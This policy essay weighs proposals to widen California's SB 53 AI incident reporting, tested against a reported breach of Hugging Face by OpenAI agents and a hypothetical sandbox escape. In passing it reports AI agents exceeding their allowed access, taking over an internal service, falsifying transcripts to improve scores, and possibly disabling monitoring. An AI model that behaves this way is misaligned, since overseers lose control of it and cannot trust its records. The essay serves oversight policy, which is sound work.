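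The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and recommends wider reporting. The Governor of California's announcement summarises the recommendation as "Expand safety incident reporting" and gives no new definition. The Governor's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions, quotes Charlie Bullock, LawAI's senior policy director, who wrote that on a quick first read the incident section seemed "very close to what I would've recommended". This suggests that the section somewhat resembles Arnold and Llerena's proposal, though their colleague's first impression is weak evidence. Bullock added that incident reporting depends a lot on the detailed wording of the legislation.

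The agency also appears to have recommended changing who counts as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, agreed that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to qualify, whatever the company's revenue. Well-funded start-ups with low sales would then face SB 53's penalty for failing to report, which they now avoid.

Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie Endowment report came out eight days before the state's, are less specific about scope, asking for "sufficient information on serious incidents". They expect incidents like the summer's to become more frequent and more serious, but warn that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. This dilemma applies to all these proposals. A definition that an agency can revise would ease it, which is a point in favour of Arnold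 and Llerena's approach.

### Two events as a test

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to two events, one real and one hypothetical. The real one is the Hugging Face breach. In the hypothetical one, an agent finds a flaw in its isolated environment during a test and gets into the rest of its developer's network. It doesn't access anyone else's systems, damage anything or hide anything. An engineer notices the next morning and easily shuts it down.

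| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Harmless escape |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| OpenAI: bypassing a third party's security and compromising its confidential information | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Newsom's order: "a range of loss-of-control incidents" | Reportable | Depends on the range |
| Arnold and Llerena: loss of control, even without harm | Reportable, except on the strictest definition | Probably not reportable |
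| Arnold and Llerena: unexpected or revealing events | Reportable | Reportable |

The trigger OpenAI has asked the state to adopt closely fits the breach it had already made public, in which its agents got past Hugging Face's defences and downloaded private code. But a developer could argue that the word "and" requires both a break-in and a loss of confidentiality. If an agent entered a hospital's network and changed the settings on its drug pumps without reading any private data, the event might not qualify. The trigger also would not cover other serious events, such as the theft of model weights or a coding agent sabotaging its developer's own filters.

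The harmless escape probably falls outside OpenAI's wording because no third party is involved. It might qualify on the argument that an agent able to defeat its developer's isolation "could" defeat someone else's, but then almost any model that was good at hacking would qualify too.

Even if California's legislators removed the requirement of death or injury from SB 53's loss-of-control category, developers' lawyers could still argue that an incident was not a loss of control, because the act does not define the term. The engineer easily regained control of the escaped agent, so that event does not meet the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report, and probably does not meet the EU's wording either. It is doubtful whether even the Hugging Face breach meets the strict definition.

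Arnold and Llerena's broader test covers the harmless escape because the escape reveals a security failure. The test might not cover later escapes of the same kind if officials already understood how they happen.

OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the state should want to know about an escape even if it affected nobody else. OpenAI staff caught agents in control of an internal service on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face. A warning could have prompted other companies to check their test environments sooner, though a report might not have prevented the breach. Under the present 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, when the attack was over, and Cal OES could not have stopped the tests in any case.

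### The case for a narrow duty

A broader reporting duty could bring Cal OES more reports than it can handle. The office may have only two staff for this work, and OpenAI alone allegedly acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing. If eight companies each reported 80 such incidents in a year, Cal OES would receive 640 reports, or about twelve a week. If reading each one and asking a few questions took half a day, the work would fill roughly three-quarters of two people's working year. They would have little time left to follow up on the one report that described something dangerous. Under a narrow duty, each report is probably serious enough to justify dropping other work.

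The number of reports, however, depends heavily on the trigger. Anthropic's review of its old test logs found only three break-ins at real organisations, so a rule covering only such break-ins would produce few reports, at least at current rates. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers cover less urgent matters in periodic reports, where they could combine similar events and leave out identifying details. Large frontier developers could use the regular summaries of risk from internal use that they must already send Cal OES. Adding a page that lists the quarter's escapes would create little work for developers or Cal OES. The Legislature would also need to relax the limits on who can read the summaries.

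The state would still need more staff. Arnold and Llerena accept that agencies will need people with the right expertise and probably some outside auditors. California could charge developers for the cost, as New York will.

A wider reporting duty could help attackers. A report on how an agent escaped partly describes a weakness in someone's security, possibly in software that thousands of companies use. A wider duty would put more of these descriptions in one state office, and Arnold and Llerena would send copies to more agencies. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, but that would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

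A short first notice largely answers this objection. A developer could tell the state that an agent had escaped through an unpatched flaw in another company's software, and that the developer had warned that company. Officials would know enough to ask questions, and a thief who obtained the notice would learn little. The developer could supply technical details once the flaw was fixed. Arnold and Llerena also recommend a simple notice, though their reason is that it leaves engineers free to contain the incident. The security risk is a much stronger reason to limit what early reports contain than to keep the state from learning that an incident happened.

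Current law is at least clear about death and injury. If harm were no longer required, the law would need another way to distinguish an incident from an ordinary software bug, and nobody has found wording that does this well. Under Arnold and Llerena's test, a developer would have to judge whether an event would change the government's understanding of risk, which is difficult without knowing what the government already understands.

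The EU's experience suggests that a broad but unclear duty can produce fewer reports than its drafters expected. Herbosch, in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, suggests that uncertainty about the law's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions of an AI incident first among the problems it identifies.

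Arnold and Llerena reply that an agency should settle such questions by writing rules. It could publish examples, answer developers' questions and correct a reporting trigger that covered too many or too few incidents. Companies might reasonably worry about giving an agency the power to expand their duties, especially one with so few specialists. The Legislature could limit that risk by listing the main reportable incidents in the statute and leaving only the details to the agency.

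The most troubling objection is that requiring more reports could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that does not notice an incident has nothing to report. If more events were reportable, and each could lead to a lawsuit, every new monitoring system would create legal risk as well as improve safety. A company could save money and avoid embarrassment by watching its agents less closely, even if it did not intend to conceal anything. OpenAI had left its own monitoring tools off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

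Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If a company must report what its assessments find, but no law specifies what an assessment must include, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose setting minimum requirements. They also cite METR and others, who argue for reporting at regular intervals so that companies aren't tempted to rush an assessment just before a product launch.

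Although its trigger is narrow, OpenAI's proposal would help here, because a duty to monitor models during training would make it much harder for a developer to avoid discovering an incident. In his order, Newsom also asked about placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers' labs. An outside evaluator with access to the logs would have less reason than an employee to overlook a problem. Either change would make it safer to widen the reporting duty, which could otherwise reward the companies that monitor their agents least.

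One alternative is to leave the current duty unchanged and make voluntary reporting easier. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would accept reports of failures, accidents, security breaches and other potentially hazardous events. Nobody would need to argue about definitions or fear a penalty for misjudging one. But companies could stay silent about the events they least want known. A voluntary channel would work better as an addition to a wider duty than as a substitute for one.

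### What aviation's near misses can teach

Aviation has decades of experience collecting reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

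The federal government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports, up to about 100,000 in a busy year. NASA alerts the aviation authorities to urgent hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

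Anthropic got a similar warning in July 2026 from OpenAI's public account of the breach, and acted on it. A confidential system could pass on such warnings when a company does not want to make an incident public.

A federal aviation rule is closer to what California needs. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of a specific list of serious incidents, even if nobody is hurt. The list includes an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, and a crew member who becomes too ill to work. Operators must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for a listed incident they file one only if the NTSB asks. Airlines have therefore already managed to operate under an arrangement like Arnold and Llerena's short notice with details on request.

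It is harder to measure how much these reporting systems have improved safety. The FAA reports that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by about 95% in the roughly two decades from the late 1990s. Reporting probably helped, but so did better collision warnings, simulators and engines, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

The sceptics' best evidence also comes from aviation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The government had the data, but officials had not acted on the pattern.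 Cal OES could easily repeat that failure if it received hundreds of reports and had nobody to analyse them.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Pilots report as individuals and receive personal protection, while SB 53 puts the duty on companies, whose reports can reach the Attorney General. The FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day, which gives NASA enough reports to look for patterns, while California has perhaps eight developers. A near miss between aircraft can be measured in feet, but there is no similar measure of how close an escaped agent came to causing a catastrophe. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can also falsify the record of what it did, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts to get a better score.

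These differences weaken the case for copying NASA's system, which depends on receiving many reports and protecting the people who file them. They matter less for the NTSB's list, which depends mainly on clear descriptions of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a reporting system. California could likewise require reports for a short list of incidents and cover everything else through voluntary reports or periodic summaries.

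A reasonable list for SB 53 would include unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also include any case in which a developer's model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems, and any in which it disables or falsifies the developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. An engineer can recognize each of these events without first deciding what the model intended or how far catastrophic risk has risen. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on the second ground and perhaps the third. The harmless escape would go into the next periodic summary.

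The monitoring item would need the most care because it may cover frequent events, such as an agent switching off a log because it slows a program down. The agency could first require a short notice of every case, then limit the rule to deliberate or repeated cases if there were too many to handle.

### Would OpenAI's proposal burden its rivals?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so its request for a tougher version attracted some suspicion. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Smaller companies would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and committees to review them. Kimura's company might gain from a monitoring mandate, so his objection did not obviously serve his own interest.

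OpenAI's statements partly support the argument. The company said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had used the same reasoning against state regulation, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

OpenAI says it wants to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Kimura himself accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI. A self-serving rule can still be sensible, so the state can judge it without deciding what OpenAI's motives are.

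The suspicion applies mainly to monitoring and security, which cost money every day. A short incident report costs almost nothing by comparison, and only a company that has had an incident must file one. The Legislature could also limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, or phase it in for smaller ones. Even without a limit, the duty would not apply to a typical start-up, because SB 53 covers only companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on computation. But exempting every smaller frontier developer would be a mistake, because a start-up's agent can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as one from OpenAI.

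The Next Web reports that Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested OpenAI was advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed its specific request. He wrote that policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so.

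### Where legislation stands

OpenAI published its proposal ten days before the Legislature's session ended on 31 August, and legislators did not change the definition of a critical safety incident in that time. In September Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations but does not widen the duty to report.

Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special session on AI. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the agency's recommendations could form the basis for one. In November, AVERI urged him to call the session or act under his existing powers. He does not appear to have done either, and nobody seems to have published a bill that would turn the November recommendations on reporting into law.

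The task will therefore probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature from January. His priorities include "full incident reporting", along with safety standards, independent verification and the power to shut models down. He has not explained what "full" means, and it could describe anything from OpenAI's narrow trigger to Arnold and Llerena's broad one.

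OpenAI has a larger plan, which it calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt compatible rules while Congress debated, and those rules would eventually become the national standard. Until New York and Illinois followed a change to California's law, a company could send all three states the reports required by the widest definition.

When the change takes effect depends on how legislators pass it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, leaving the current definition in place for another year. An urgency bill could take effect as soon as Becerra signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill from a special session needs only a majority and takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends.
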